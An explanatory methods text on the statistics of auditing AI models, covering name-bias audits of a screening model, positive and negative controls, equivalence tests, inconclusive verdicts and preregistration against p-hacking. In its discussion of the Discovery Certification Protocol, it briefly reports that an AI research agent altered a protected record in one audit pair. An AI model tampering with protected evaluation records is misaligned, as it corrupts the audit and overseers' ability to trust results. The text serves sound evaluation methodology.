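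The auditor can often reduce the number of applications by submitting each one in both versions. The sample size then depends on how often the two versions receive different decisions. If changing the name changes the decision on 10% of applications, she needs about 1,160 pairs to detect a three-point gap with 90% power, compared with 5,830 applications in each arm of the unpaired design. Asking the model about each application several times also helps by averaging out randomness in its answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example by Miller in which more responses per question cut the minimum detectable effect (the smallest difference a study can reliably distinguish from noise) from 13.2% to 7.5%.

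She should also allow for answers she can't use. If she expects to lose 10% of them, Hickey and colleagues' adjustment raises 515 to 515 / 0.9, which rounds up to 573. This makes up for the lost answers only if they are lost at random. If the model refuses to answer more often for one group of names, a larger sample will only give a more precise estimate of the same distorted result.

### Three pass marks for the positive control

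The most lenient pass mark is a statistically significant effect in the right direction. At 515 applications per arm, any measured gap above about six points passes. If a fault halves every effect, the certificate's effect falls from ten points to five, and the control still passes 36% of the time.

Collecting more data makes this pass mark even more lenient. At 5,830 per arm, the half-strength procedure passes almost every time, because five points is easy to distinguish from zero. *Sensei*, a paper on sample sizes for cell counts, likewise notes that a large enough study can find statistical significance in a shift of only 0.01% in how common a cell type is.

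The auditor can instead state a floor and require the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed it. The table compares a five-point floor with the other two pass marks, both for a procedure that works and for one that halves every effect.

| Pass mark | Works, 515 per arm | Halves effects, 515 per arm | Works, 5,830 per arm | Halves effects, 5,830 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant, in the right direction | 90% | 36% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
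| 95% interval entirely above 5 points | 37% | 2.5% | Over 99% | 2.5% |
| Estimate within 3 points of the published 10 | 67% | 25% | Over 99% | 2% |

The floor stops the half-strength procedure at either sample size, but at 515 applications per arm it also stops a working procedure most of the time. The study now has to distinguish ten points from five, which takes about 2,060 applications per arm for 90% power. Applying the floor to the estimate alone would take fewer applications, but the half-strength procedure would then pass about half the time, however many she used.

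A procedure with a smaller loss can still pass a floor. At 5,830 applications per arm, one that loses a quarter of every effect passes the five-point floor 77% of the time. How much loss is tolerable depends on the effect the audit is meant to detect. If a fault halves a three-point name gap, the audit's power at that sample size falls from 90% to 37%, while a 20% loss would reduce it to 74%. An eight-point floor would therefore be safer, but a working procedure would need almost 12,900 applications per arm to have a 90% chance of passing it.

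Requiring an estimate close to the published value catches inflated effects. If a bug doubles the certificate's effect to 20 points, the control passes the other two marks but fails this one. However, the published value may be wrong. Studies with unusually large estimates are more likely to reach significance and be published, so published effects tend to be too large. If the certificate really adds six points and an earlier study reported ten, a sound procedure with 5,830 applications per arm will give an estimate within three points of the published figure only 14% of the time.

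A floor is the best choice for most audits, provided the sample is large enough. An auditor who already plans to send 5,830 applications per arm for the name comparison can use the same number for the control, and a working procedure will then hardly ever fail the five-point floor.

### A limit on false alarms

The negative control, a comparison of identical applications, also needs a numerical limit on false positives. One significant result is little evidence that the procedure is faulty, because at the 5% level a working procedure gives a significant result in one of every 20 runs on average. As Gan notes, the observed share of false positives also varies around 5% by chance.

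With 20 runs, the auditor might fail the procedure if four or more produce false alarms. A procedure whose actual false alarm rate is 5% would then fail only 1.6% of the time, but one with a rate of 20% would fail only 59% of the time. With 100 runs and a rule of failing the procedure at ten or more false alarms, these figures become 2.8% and over 99%.

A hundred runs at 515 per arm take 103,000 queries. If that is too expensive, she can do one large run and check that its interval lies close to zero. This would reveal a bug that adds a constant false gap, but it could miss an analysis that makes intervals too narrow by understating the noise, for instance by treating ten answers about one application as if they came from ten applicants.

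She can also measure how well the procedure separates the two controls. Laboratories that screen chemicals for possible drugs use the strictly standardised mean difference for this. Applied to repeated runs of an audit, it is

separation = (average gap in positive control − average gap in negative control) / √(s₊² + s₋²)

where s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of the gaps across runs. For the ten-point control at 515 per arm, the separation is about 2.3, which means that a run of the positive control will show a larger gap than a run of the negative control 99% of the time. For a three-point control it is 0.7, and the figure falls to 75%.

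The laboratories usually set a higher standard for a stronger control. They would rate a separation of 2.3 as excellent for a moderate control but inferior for a very strong one, which should be much easier to distinguish from nothing. Their cut-offs come from a different kind of experiment, so an auditor shouldn't copy the numbers, but a stronger control should have a higher pass mark in an audit too.

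Each control still needs its own limit, because a bug that adds five points to every gap leaves the separation at 2.3, even though the audit now reports a gap between identical applications.

### When a working audit fails a control by chance

An auditor who runs several controls will sometimes see one fail even when nothing is wrong. If three independent controls each have 90% power, the probability that all three pass is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. With five controls, the probability is 59%. Controls that share the same applications tend to pass or fail together, so the chance that all of them pass is somewhat higher.

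Missing significance by chance is mainly a risk for the most informative controls. With 5,830 per arm, a control with a ten-point effect almost always reaches significance, but one matched to the three-point target effect misses it 10% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to give each control more power. For all three to pass 90% of the time, each needs 96.5% power, because 0.965 cubed is about 0.90. That raises the sample per arm from 5,830 to about 7,920 for a three-point control, and from 515 to 700 for a ten-point control.

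If that costs too much, the auditor can allow one repeat of any failed control, on new applications. Each control then passes 99% of the time, and all three pass 97% of the time. But a procedure that detects nothing also has two chances to produce a significant gap in the right direction, so its probability of passing a given control rises from 2.5% to about 5%. The auditor has to decide on the repeat before the first run, because otherwise she could keep repeating a control until it passed.

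Requiring only two passes out of three also gives a working audit a 97% chance of passing, but this rule makes sense only if the controls test the same links. If one control tests whether names reach the model and the other two test the parser, she may ignore the failure that matters. In that case, she could let the control closest to the target decide whether the audit passes and use the others to help locate faults.

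### Testing for the absence of a meaningful effect

Suppose the controls pass and the recommendation rates for the two groups of names differ by 0.5 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. No finite sample could prove that the gap is exactly zero. The auditor can test whether the gap is too small to matter, but she first has to specify the smallest gap that would matter.

This threshold is the smallest effect of interest. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients with back pain mark their pain on a 100 mm line. The threshold is 9 mm, the difference at which patients begin to say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". For the screening model, the auditor might reason that a three-point gap among 10,000 applicants means 300 fewer recommendations, and that anything larger would be unacceptable. Hickey and colleagues stress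 that choosing the threshold takes knowledge of the subject and that a statistician can't do it alone.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to use the threshold. The auditor sets bounds of −3 and +3 points and runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. The first tests whether she can reject a gap of −3 or lower, and the second a gap of +3 or higher. If she rejects both, she concludes that the gap lies within the bounds. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses 5% in one tail.

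With recommendation rates near 50%, the interval is

0.5 ± 1.645 × 100 × √(0.5 / n)

| Applications per arm | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Result with bounds of ±3 |
|---|---|---|
| 515 | −4.6 to 5.6 | Equivalence not established |
| 5,830 | −1.0 to 2.0 | Equivalent |

With 515 per arm, the test could not have succeeded even if the measured gap were exactly zero, because the interval is about ten points wide and the bounds are only six points apart. With 5,830 per arm, it succeeds 89% of the time if the true gap is zero and 69% if it is one point.

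An effect can be both statistically significant and equivalent, meaning that it is real but too small to matter. With 50,000 applications per arm, a one-point gap would be both. A result can also be neither significant nor equivalent, as with 515 applications per arm.

Researchers disagree about how to set the bounds. Lakens suggests that researchers who have no theoretical or practical basis for a threshold should use the smallest effect their resources let them detect reliably. Kummervold, Johnsen and colleagues (2012), in *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, argue that the margin should not depend on the sample size. Lakens's suggestion is reasonable in psychology, where theories rarely specify which effects are too small to matter. But in an audit it would reward a company for testing less, since a smaller sample would justify wider bounds and make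 "no meaningful bias" easier to claim.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, reports the tightest margin that the data support instead of choosing a bound. In the screening example, that margin would be 5.6 points at 515 per arm and 2.0 points at 5,830. Readers with different thresholds can all use these figures, although someone still has to decide whether two points is small enough. An auditor can report this margin alongside a verdict on the bounds she set beforehand.

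When the known effect comes from a published study, replication researchers sometimes set the bound at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited* explains that the odds were at least two to one against the original study detecting anything smaller. Lakens applies this to a study with 21 people per group that found harsher moral judgements after exposure to organic food. The bound was 0.384 points on a seven-point scale. A replication with 184 people found a difference of 0.03 and could reject effects beyond the bound. An auditor who fails to reproduce a published effect could run the same test, but a fault in her own procedure would also make the effect look small.

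An equivalence test does not remove the need for a positive control. A program that records "recommended" for every applicant would pass the test with a gap of zero and an interval of zero width. Kummervold and colleagues warn of the same problem in medical trials. Of the 16 studies they reviewed that claimed to show a remote health service was no worse than the usual one, 7 had only tested for a difference and found none.

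### How well published claims of "no loss" are supported

Developers of compressed language models often make a similar claim, that compression barely reduces accuracy. Compression usually means storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision to make the model cheaper to run. Singh (*Certifying Compressed Language Models*, 2026) collected 17 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and vendor documentation, and excluded one that did not meet the registered inclusion rule. None of the remaining 16 sources had stated in advance how much loss would count as negligible. Five reported too little for Singh to judge whether their evaluations were large enough.

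With a margin of two points, 10 of the evaluations behind the other 11 claims had more test questions than Singh's calculation required. The exception was the paper on GPTQ, a compression method, which used 1,838 questions but by that calculation needed 2,010. Singh treats this as a borderline case because the requirement depends on how often the original and compressed models disagree about a question. No source reported that rate, so Singh estimated it from similar public results. If the rate were 11.9% instead of the estimated 13.0%, the GPTQ evaluation would have been large enough.

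Singh's formula for the number of questions is

n = p_d × (z_α + z_β)² / m²

where p_d is the disagreement rate and m is the margin. It assumes that the two models are equally accurate, and it understates the requirement. An equivalence test can fail at either bound, so Lakens's formula uses z_β/2 where Singh uses z_β. With Singh's numbers, the intended 80% power is really about 60%, and reaching 80% takes nearly 40% more questions. The GPTQ evaluation would then need about 2,780, and would fall slightly short even at the lower quartile of the disagreement rates Singh considered. The other ten would still be large enough.

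The choice of margin had a much bigger effect on the audit. Singh's first pass found one claim with too few questions. He then reinterpreted his registered plan and used each source's own reported loss as its margin, which raised the count to five. He removed one of these for a separate reason, and his reported count stayed at four for ten days. He then decided that a measured loss was not a margin anyone had declared and returned to a two-point margin for every claim, which left only the original one.

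Singh also examined 1,707 public comparisons of compressed and original models on individual tasks, many of them with few questions. About 71% neither established that the two models' accuracy was within two points nor detected a difference. In 145 comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Similarly, the screening model could recommend two versions of an application at the same overall rate even if changing the name changes the decision for many applicants.

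## Deciding in advance what counts as inconclusive

Suppose three auditors test the screening model and all report that they found no name bias. The first auditor's certificate control failed. The second auditor's control passed, but with 515 applications per arm, her 90% interval for the name gap ran from −4.6 to 5.6 points. The third ran out of money after a tenth of her queries. None of them has shown that the model treats the names equally. The first needs to repair her procedure, the second needs a larger sample, and the third needs to finish her queries.

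All three results are inconclusive. An auditor should say so, give the reason, and write down before the run what will count as each.

### Failed, imprecise or unfinished

A failed control usually points to a fault in the procedure, which sending more applications won't fix. But a control, like any test, can also fail because it was too small to pass. The main test in *SteerCheck* had this problem at first. Luo and colleagues began by comparing their steering vector with 100 vectors from each of three families. Even a vector that beat all 300 would have had a corrected p-value of 3/101, or about 0.03, but they required a value below 0.01. They raised the number to 320 per family, which brought the lowest possible value down to 0.0093. An auditor can check before the run that the best possible result would pass.

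A positive control can fail to produce the effect that the audit is supposed to detect. In *CleanScore*, the manipulation check failed for a control that used a set of school science questions called ARC, so the study could not confirm that there was anything to detect. If an audit finds nothing in such a case, the control is inconclusive and should not be counted as passed or failed.

Whole audits can be unfinished too. *CleanScore* lists a larger audit, built on 800 school mathematics problems, that its researchers registered, amended four times and have not run. Priest registered an extension from 1,000 to 4,000 complaints for one of his hypotheses, but dropped it after a review of whether it was material, before generating any new data. Both disclose this. They should, because a researcher who can abandon a plan without saying so can stop whenever the results so far suit him. Four times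 as many complaints would have halved the width of Priest's interval, so readers should judge that hypothesis by the wider interval from the original 1,000.

### A null result that leaves a large effect possible

A wide interval can leave many effect sizes plausible, as a recent trial shows. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either alone or with language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

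The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the models might have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The trial was designed to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of 2.15. That ratio lies inside the interval, so the trial could not rule out a relative effect of that size.

Far fewer people finished the trial than the researchers had expected, and the researchers call it underpowered. They estimate its power to detect a doubling of the odds at about 36%. If a doubling and no effect were equally likely beforehand, and the false positive rate is 5%, a null result from such a trial still leaves a 40% chance that the models double the odds.

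The result looks more informative in percentage points. A standard calculation from the same counts gives an interval for the difference of roughly −10 to +7 points, which excludes the planned gain of 21.6 points. So whether the trial was inconclusive depends on whether the smallest effect of interest is defined as a ratio or a difference. Someone worried about rare successes by dangerous novices would probably care about the ratio. Researchers can defend either choice if they make it before the trial.

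After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a more sensitive model and estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This moved the best estimate from a slight disadvantage to a benefit of about 40%, although both intervals include no effect. They conclude in their abstract that language models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". This goes a little further than the main result allows, and it would be safer to say that the trial detected no increase and could not exclude a doubling.

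The trial also had no arm that received help known to work, such as an experienced tutor, so it is unclear whether any help would have raised such low completion rates. The cell culture task, which most participants completed, gives some evidence that the trial could detect a benefit. On that task, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.059).

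### Six possible results and what to write about them

For the screening model, the auditor can set out the possible results of the positive control and of the name comparison in a table. She counts equivalence as shown if the 90% interval for the name gap lies within ±3 points, even if the gap is statistically significant. She counts an effect as found if the gap is significant and any part of the interval falls outside those bounds. She labels any other result for names "neither". Each cell of the table gives a verdict and a sentence she may write, with illustrative numbers.

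| Result for names | Control passed | Control failed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect found | Effect present. "Changing the name changed the recommendation rate by 4 points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.8)." | Inconclusive, gap unexplained. "We recorded a 4-point gap, but the procedure missed a known effect, and a fault may have caused the gap." |
| Equivalence shown | No meaningful effect. "Any gap between these names is smaller than 3 points." | Inconclusive, control failed. "The procedure missed a known effect, so the small gap is not evidence of equal treatment." |
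| Neither | Inconclusive, interval too wide. "A gap of up to 5.6 points remains possible." | Inconclusive, control failed and interval too wide. "This audit supports no conclusion about names." |

If she doesn't finish the run, none of the six applies, and she reports how far she got and why she stopped.

The most misleading outcome is probably a failed control combined with apparent equivalence. The program that records every applicant as recommended produces this outcome, and an auditor who left the control out of her report would seem to have valid evidence of equivalence.

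Even when an audit passes its positive control, a negative result holds only for the conditions tested. In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) audited language models for a programming error that lets information about later words leak into the processing of earlier ones. Their first round used texts of 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) and found every error they had planted, but no natural ones. They then tried longer texts on more models. Two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, leaked, but only from token 256 in one and token 128 in the other. A 48-token audit would have missed both errors however well it did on its controls, so a report of "no leak" would have been true only if limited to texts of that length.

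### When the control fails but an effect appears

People disagree about the case where the procedure detects no effect of the certificate but finds a gap between names. One side argues that the failed control no longer matters, because a positive control exists to make null results interpretable and a procedure that has found a gap can evidently detect something. Drug trials offer some support for this view. If a new drug beats a placebo, the trial doesn't need a third arm to show that it could detect a working drug, and the FDA guidance treats assay sensitivity separately for equivalence and superiority trials. The control may also have failed for a reason other than a flaw in the procedure, such as the certificate having no effect on this model's responses.

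The numbers from the first section seem to support this side. The reader who gave the procedure an 80% chance of working lowers that to 30% when the control fails. If the audit then finds a gap between names, he should still put the chance of a real effect at 86%.

The reader's figure of 86% is right only if a broken procedure reports false effects just 5% of the time, which the other side disputes. Suppose the auditor's software cuts off every application after a fixed number of characters. The certificate comes last, so the model never receives it, and the control fails. Longer names push a little more of the work history past the limit, so applicants with longer names do slightly worse. If the names in one group are longer on average, the same fault that broke the control also produces a gap between the groups, which has nothing to do with what the names suggest. If broken procedures give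 false positives half the time, the reader's 86% falls to 63%.

So the disagreement is about how often a faulty procedure produces false effects, and a negative control can measure that. The exact copies used so far would not detect this fault, because the software cuts both copies at the same place. The auditor needs two sets of names that suggest the same background but differ in length. A gap between those sets would reveal the fault. If she finds no gap, the fault becomes a less likely explanation for the gap between the original groups.

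Some studies build the negative control into the measurement. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) registered controls meant to ensure that the measuring apparatus alone could not produce a positive result. One score had to stay exactly the same when the researchers shuffled the rows of data. Another counted only if it exceeded, by a registered margin of 0.20, the score obtained after deliberately breaking the alignment in question.

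A negative control matters even when the positive control passes. For comparison, Kim and colleagues tried an existing check that detected all 24 errors they had planted in a small model, but it also reported an error before they had planted any. A failed negative control should therefore make all six cells inconclusive, even where results appear equivalent, because a bug that adds five points to every gap could cancel a real gap of five points in the other direction.

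An audit that finds a gap but fails its positive control should count as inconclusive. If the auditor accepts effects whether or not the control passes, but accepts equivalence only when it passes, her audits will report too many effects. Calling these results inconclusive has a drawback too, since a company auditing its own model could escape an unwelcome finding by letting the control fail. The auditor can limit this by committing in advance to publish the gap along with the failed control, and to test for the gap again on new applications once she has repaired the procedure.

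### One control for each model, or one for all

An audit of several models needs a positive control for each, as Kim and colleagues found by accident. Their method gives a model two texts that differ only in the last token and compares its internal activations at every earlier position. In a correctly built model, the two sets of activations are exactly equal. As a positive control, they planted eight kinds of error at three depths in each of eight public models, and the audit located all 192 errors.

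Three further models, from the Falcon-H1 family, also showed no difference at any position, but the audit found none of the 24 errors planted in each of them. As loaded on the researchers' machine, these models gave identical outputs for different inputs, so no comparison could have found anything. If the researchers had relied on the controls from the other eight models, they would have published three false clean verdicts. They now call a model clean only if that same loaded copy has passed its own control, and they list the rest as not audited. Their software could not plant errors in a few models, and they call a clean verdict on those provisional.

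A single shared control can still test the parts of the procedure that all the models share. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026), no language model passed the full set of tests, but the same analysis gave positive results when the researchers compared brain recordings with other brain recordings and when they implanted an artificial signal. A general failure of the analysis is therefore unlikely to explain the models' results. But these controls can't show that the software read each model's activations correctly. It is sensible to run one thorough control for the shared analysis and a smaller one for each model, covering the loading, the queries and the parsing.

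The auditor should also calculate power separately for each model, because a sample that is large enough for one can be nearly useless for another. *CleanScore* reports a calculation made in planning its larger audit: with 300 control items, three models would have had a power of 0.5% or less at an effect of ten points.

She should not average the controls across models. If nine models show the ten-point certificate gap and the tenth shows none, the average is nine points, well above a five-point floor even though the control failed on the tenth model. Luo and colleagues registered a rule against pooling models for their steering tests.

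When some controls fail, the conclusion covers only the models that passed. Suppose seven of ten models pass, and two of those show a name gap while five show equivalence. The auditor can report a gap in two of the seven models she could audit, but not in "two of ten", which would count the other three as clean. She also can't rank those three against the rest, and she shouldn't assume that the seven are typical. Several of the models that Kim and colleagues could not audit combine different architectures and need special graphics-card software to load, so a survey that dropped them without saying so would have left out a particular kind of model.

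If each control has 99% power and the controls fail independently, the chance that two or more fail in ten sound audits is only 0.4%. If two do fail, the auditor should look for a fault in the software the audits share before relying on the other eight results.

### Checks that journals require before seeing results

Some journals already make researchers settle much of this in advance. For a registered report, the journal reviews the question, methods and planned analysis before the study takes place, and commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) explains that the researchers then carry out the approved plan and submit the results for a second review, in which reviewers check that the researchers kept to the plan and that the conclusions follow from the evidence.

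Chambers and Tzavella cite an analysis of 296 hypotheses in registered reports, in which 60% of results were null, about five times the rate in ordinary papers. Badly run studies easily produce null results, so a journal that has promised to publish such results needs some protection against those studies.

The protection is a set of outcome-neutral criteria, which are conditions that the data must meet before they can test the hypothesis and that do not depend on whether it is true. PCI Registered Reports, a service that reviews study plans independently of any journal, gives as examples positive controls and the absence of floor and ceiling effects, where nearly everyone scores at the bottom or the top of the scale. Under the guidelines in PsychOpen's *Registered Reports*, reviewers check at the second review whether the data met the approved conditions.

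The criteria must be independent of the hypothesis, because a journal could otherwise use them to reject results it finds dull. For the screening model, the auditor might require a certificate gap above five points and an overall recommendation rate between 20% and 80%. Both conditions can hold whether or not names affect the model's recommendations. She could not require the model to treat some names differently to show that it reads them, because an unbiased model would fail.

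The novice trial could have used such a criterion. If Hong and colleagues had pre-registered a requirement that at least 15% of the internet-only group complete the core tasks, the observed 6.6% would have made the main comparison inconclusive, regardless of the other group's results.

Chambers and Tzavella also tell reviewers to check that a positive control has its own sample-size plan, with the same minimum power as the main tests. A journal may reject a finished study that fails its criteria, but this seems to be rare. At the three journals where Chambers handled registered reports, the rejection rate at the second review was zero. This may be because nearly all the studies met their criteria or because the editors were lenient.

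Journals also differ on how much risk of an inconclusive result they will accept. Springer's *Registered report guidelines* let researchers with limited resources set a maximum sample size, but only if an inconclusive result at that size would still be important to the field. The *Journal of Consumer Research*'s *Registered Report Guidelines* (2026) warn that the format does not suit speculative questions for which some outcomes would be uninformative, and let researchers use pilot data to show that a meaningful test is likely. An auditor can apply the same reasoning to the six-cell table. If her power calculation suggests that she will probably find neither an effect nor equivalence, she should enlarge the study or not run it.

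### The verdicts of the Discovery Certification Protocol

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong et al., 2026) applies a similar scheme. Its Discovery Certification Protocol tests whether an AI research agent needed its own experiments to reach a result. Fresh agents receive the same starting information, but not the original agent's measurements, and try to match its score. One success refutes the claim that the experiments were needed. If all 96 attempts fail, the researchers can say with 99% confidence that a new attempt would succeed less than 4.7% of the time, which is below their limit of 5%. An optional second test compares agents that receive real experimental feedback with agents that receive uninformative replies.

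| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pass | The registered numerical and audit checks succeed |
| Refuted | A fresh agent matches the result, or a condition of the claim clearly fails |
| Inconclusive, audit incomplete | The controls are inadequate, or part of the comparison is missing or compromised |
| Inconclusive, statistical uncertainty | The intervals do not settle the question |
| Not evaluated | The researchers omitted an optional test, or an earlier result blocked it |

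The scheme's main strength is that it gives a reason for every inconclusive verdict. But "audit incomplete" covers both failed controls and unfinished work. One small development run received this label because its controls were inadequate. The lower bound on their success rate was 0.07, while the main audits required 0.8. Two successes in two attempts would give that bound at the error rate the main audits used, so the controls may well have worked but been too few. At that error rate, reaching 0.8 takes 24 successes in a row.

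Two audits on real data, Yacht and Ionosphere, passed the main test but were inconclusive on the feedback test. In Ionosphere, all 60 comparison pairs were usable, but the intervals were too wide. Yacht was incomplete because an agent altered a protected record in one of its 60 pairs. Yacht's interval for the effect of feedback, −0.08 to 0.57, also missed the protocol's requirement of a lower end of at least 0.30, so repairing the damaged pair would not have made the result conclusive. A verdict should therefore list every reason that applies.

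The controls in these two audits were also weak. Agents had to copy a marker from a file and submit it, and all 45 attempts in each audit succeeded. This shows that the agents could read and write files, but it is hardly evidence that they would have found another route to the result if one existed. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that a control shows only that agents can perform the operation it tests. They also calculate that if a route works on 1% of attempts, 96 attempts would have only a 62% chance of revealing it.

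Another audit, Dry Bean, was inconclusive under its original rules because one of the 96 agents had created an extra file, containing only public information, in a reserved folder. After scoring the attempts, the researchers changed the rule so that such a file no longer made the audit inconclusive, and both tests then passed. The new rule is reasonable, and they might well have adopted it beforehand if they had thought of it. But because they already knew the scores, they report the original verdict alongside the new one and label the passes exploratory.

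## How flexible choices produce false findings and what registration stops

Ning and colleagues disclosed that they had changed the Dry Bean rule after seeing the scores. But an auditor who tries a second prompt because the first gave a dull result usually tells nobody, and may not think of it as changing a rule. A few such choices can turn chance variation into a finding or hide a real effect.

### One comparison, 576 versions

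Suppose the auditor of the screening model has written three prompts and can query two versions of the model at two temperatures (the temperature controls how random the answers are). She has two parsers and two rules for excluding unreadable answers. She can compare the groups by recommendation rate, average score or rank, and she can include all applicants, only women, only men or only applicants for senior posts. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 576 versions of one comparison between names, and she could defend any of them to a reviewer.

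If names have no effect, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one of *k* independent tests produces one is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

which is 40% for 10 tests and 64% for 20.

Tests on the same applications are rarely independent. If two prompts draw almost the same answers from the model, a fluke in the first will usually appear in the second too, so the second test adds little to the chance of a false positive. For ten tests whose statistics all have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive is about 29%. At a correlation of 0.9 it is about 13%, and if the ten tests are identical it is 5%. More tests raise the chance again, so having 576 versions to choose from can offset much of the effect of correlation.

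She could correct for this by testing each of ten comparisons at 0.5%, which brings the overall false positive rate back to about 5%. But readers can check the correction only if they know she ran ten comparisons and not fifty. Even a single test can have a raised false positive rate if she chose it after looking at the data and would have chosen another had the data looked different. Registering the tests before she sees the data addresses both problems, because the registration shows how many tests she planned and that the data did not influence her choice.

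### Hiding a real effect

An auditor who hopes to find nothing can use the same choices. Suppose the three-point name gap is real and each version of her audit has 90% power. If she runs ten independent versions, there is a 65% chance that at least one will miss the gap. With 50% power, she is almost certain to get the null result she wants. Correcting for multiple tests makes this easier, because it requires stronger evidence to detect a gap.

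A researcher who wants to report no difference can choose an analysis that makes one harder to detect. Using a parser that records every unreadable answer as a 5 will shrink the gap, and analyzing only a small subgroup will widen the confidence interval. Requiring the positive control to pass in whichever version of the analysis she reports makes this harder, provided that the control effect is about as small as the target effect.

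In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much freedom such choices give when language models label texts for social scientists, a job much like scoring another model's answers in an audit. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published research with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

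At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses on which the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show an effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one produced a significant effect in the opposite direction in 68.3%. Using only the seven best models, the researchers could still produce a false effect in 69.7% of cases and hide a real one in 68.1%.

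Some of the "false" effects may be real, because a non-significant result from human labels does not show that an effect is absent. A high success rate is also unsurprising with at least 90 combinations per hypothesis, since 90 independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 99% of the time.

The error rates for a single combination, without any searching, are more worrying. GPT-4o had the lowest overall risk of a wrong conclusion, yet on average it produced a false effect for 26% of the hypotheses where none existed and missed 32% of the real effects. Most of that 26% must come from labelling mistakes that differ between the groups. Registering one prompt and one model in advance would have prevented the search for a convenient result, but not these mistakes.

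### Choosing the meaning afterwards

An auditor can follow her planned analysis exactly and still decide afterwards what the result means. Suppose the planned comparison gives a gap of two points with an interval from 0.2 to 3.8. Depending on whether she wants a finding, she can call this a disparity that affects thousands of applicants or ordinary variation of the kind any such system shows. Nobody who reruns her analysis will find an error, because the number is correct. To prevent this, she has to register both the test and what each result will mean, as in the six-cell table.

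*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case from American crime laboratories, which use probabilistic genotyping software to compare DNA from a crime scene with DNA from a suspect. The software returns a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if someone else did. A ratio above 1 supports the suspect having contributed, so a false positive is a ratio above 1 for a person who did not contribute. Each laboratory has to test the software before using it in criminal cases, and its test reports can influence whether a judge admits the evidence.

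Jin and colleagues compared five of these reports, all on the program STRmix, with ASB 018, an American standard for such tests. The standard defines validation partly as showing that a system meets its "predetermined specifications", but it does not require laboratories to write those specifications down, and the reports often did not include any. In the Maryland State Police's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". One report from New York's Office of Chief Medical Examiner defined specificity as the ability to "reliably exclude noncontributors", but described some of the software's false positives as expected and "not a failure of STRmix". A later report from the same office called such results "not unexpected".

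None of the five reports called any observed failure unacceptable or used the failures to rule out particular kinds of DNA sample. Some relied on trained analysts to notice the errors in real cases, without testing whether analysts do.

The laboratories may well have been right that some false positives were to be expected. Relatives share a lot of DNA, and even a correct likelihood ratio will sometimes wrongly favor the conclusion that an unrelated person contributed to a sample. But probability theory limits how often this should happen. If the ratios are correct, on average no more than one in 1,000 unrelated non-contributors should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. A laboratory could have written that limit down before the test and then checked whether its results exceeded it. A false negative rate of 16% would have failed a limit of 10% but met a limit of 20%. Without a limit, it is unclear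 what rate the Maryland laboratory would have called unexpected.

Five reports on one program are a small sample, given that Jin and colleagues estimate that about a hundred such reports exist. They also looked only at what the laboratories wrote. Some laboratories may have had firm expectations that they never recorded, but an outsider cannot check those.

Agreeing in advance on what a result will mean also restricts the auditor's critics. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* (2025) points out that when supporters and opponents of a theory agree on a design before the study, the opponents are less free to dismiss the evidence. If the company behind the screening model agrees beforehand that the certificate is a fair control and that a gap of three points would matter, it will find it harder to dismiss a gap of four.

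### Registering a study for a model nobody has released

Registration works best when the results don't exist yet. A medical researcher cannot look up how next year's patients will respond, but an auditor can query a language model, read the answers, change the prompt and register whichever version worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this kind of p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. The researcher develops her procedure on current models and registers it, together with a rule for which future models are eligible. She then runs the study on the first eligible model to come out.

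Their template adapts the eight-field form of AsPredicted, a registration website. The most important addition is the eligibility rule, which has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a newly released model qualifies. It can include a price limit or a minimum benchmark score. The researcher registers the exact prompts and settings, the formula for calculating the outcome from valid answers, and the share of invalid answers at which she will abandon a model and move on to the next. She also registers what she will do if a provider launches a new family of models or withdraws an old one.

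Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks in which they knew there was nothing to find. In the first, a model classified each of 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. The reviews date from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available, so the researchers assumed that people had written all of them. In the second, the model picked the day with fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. An unscrupulous researcher could claim that an intervention between the two days had worked, but there had been no intervention, and the second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

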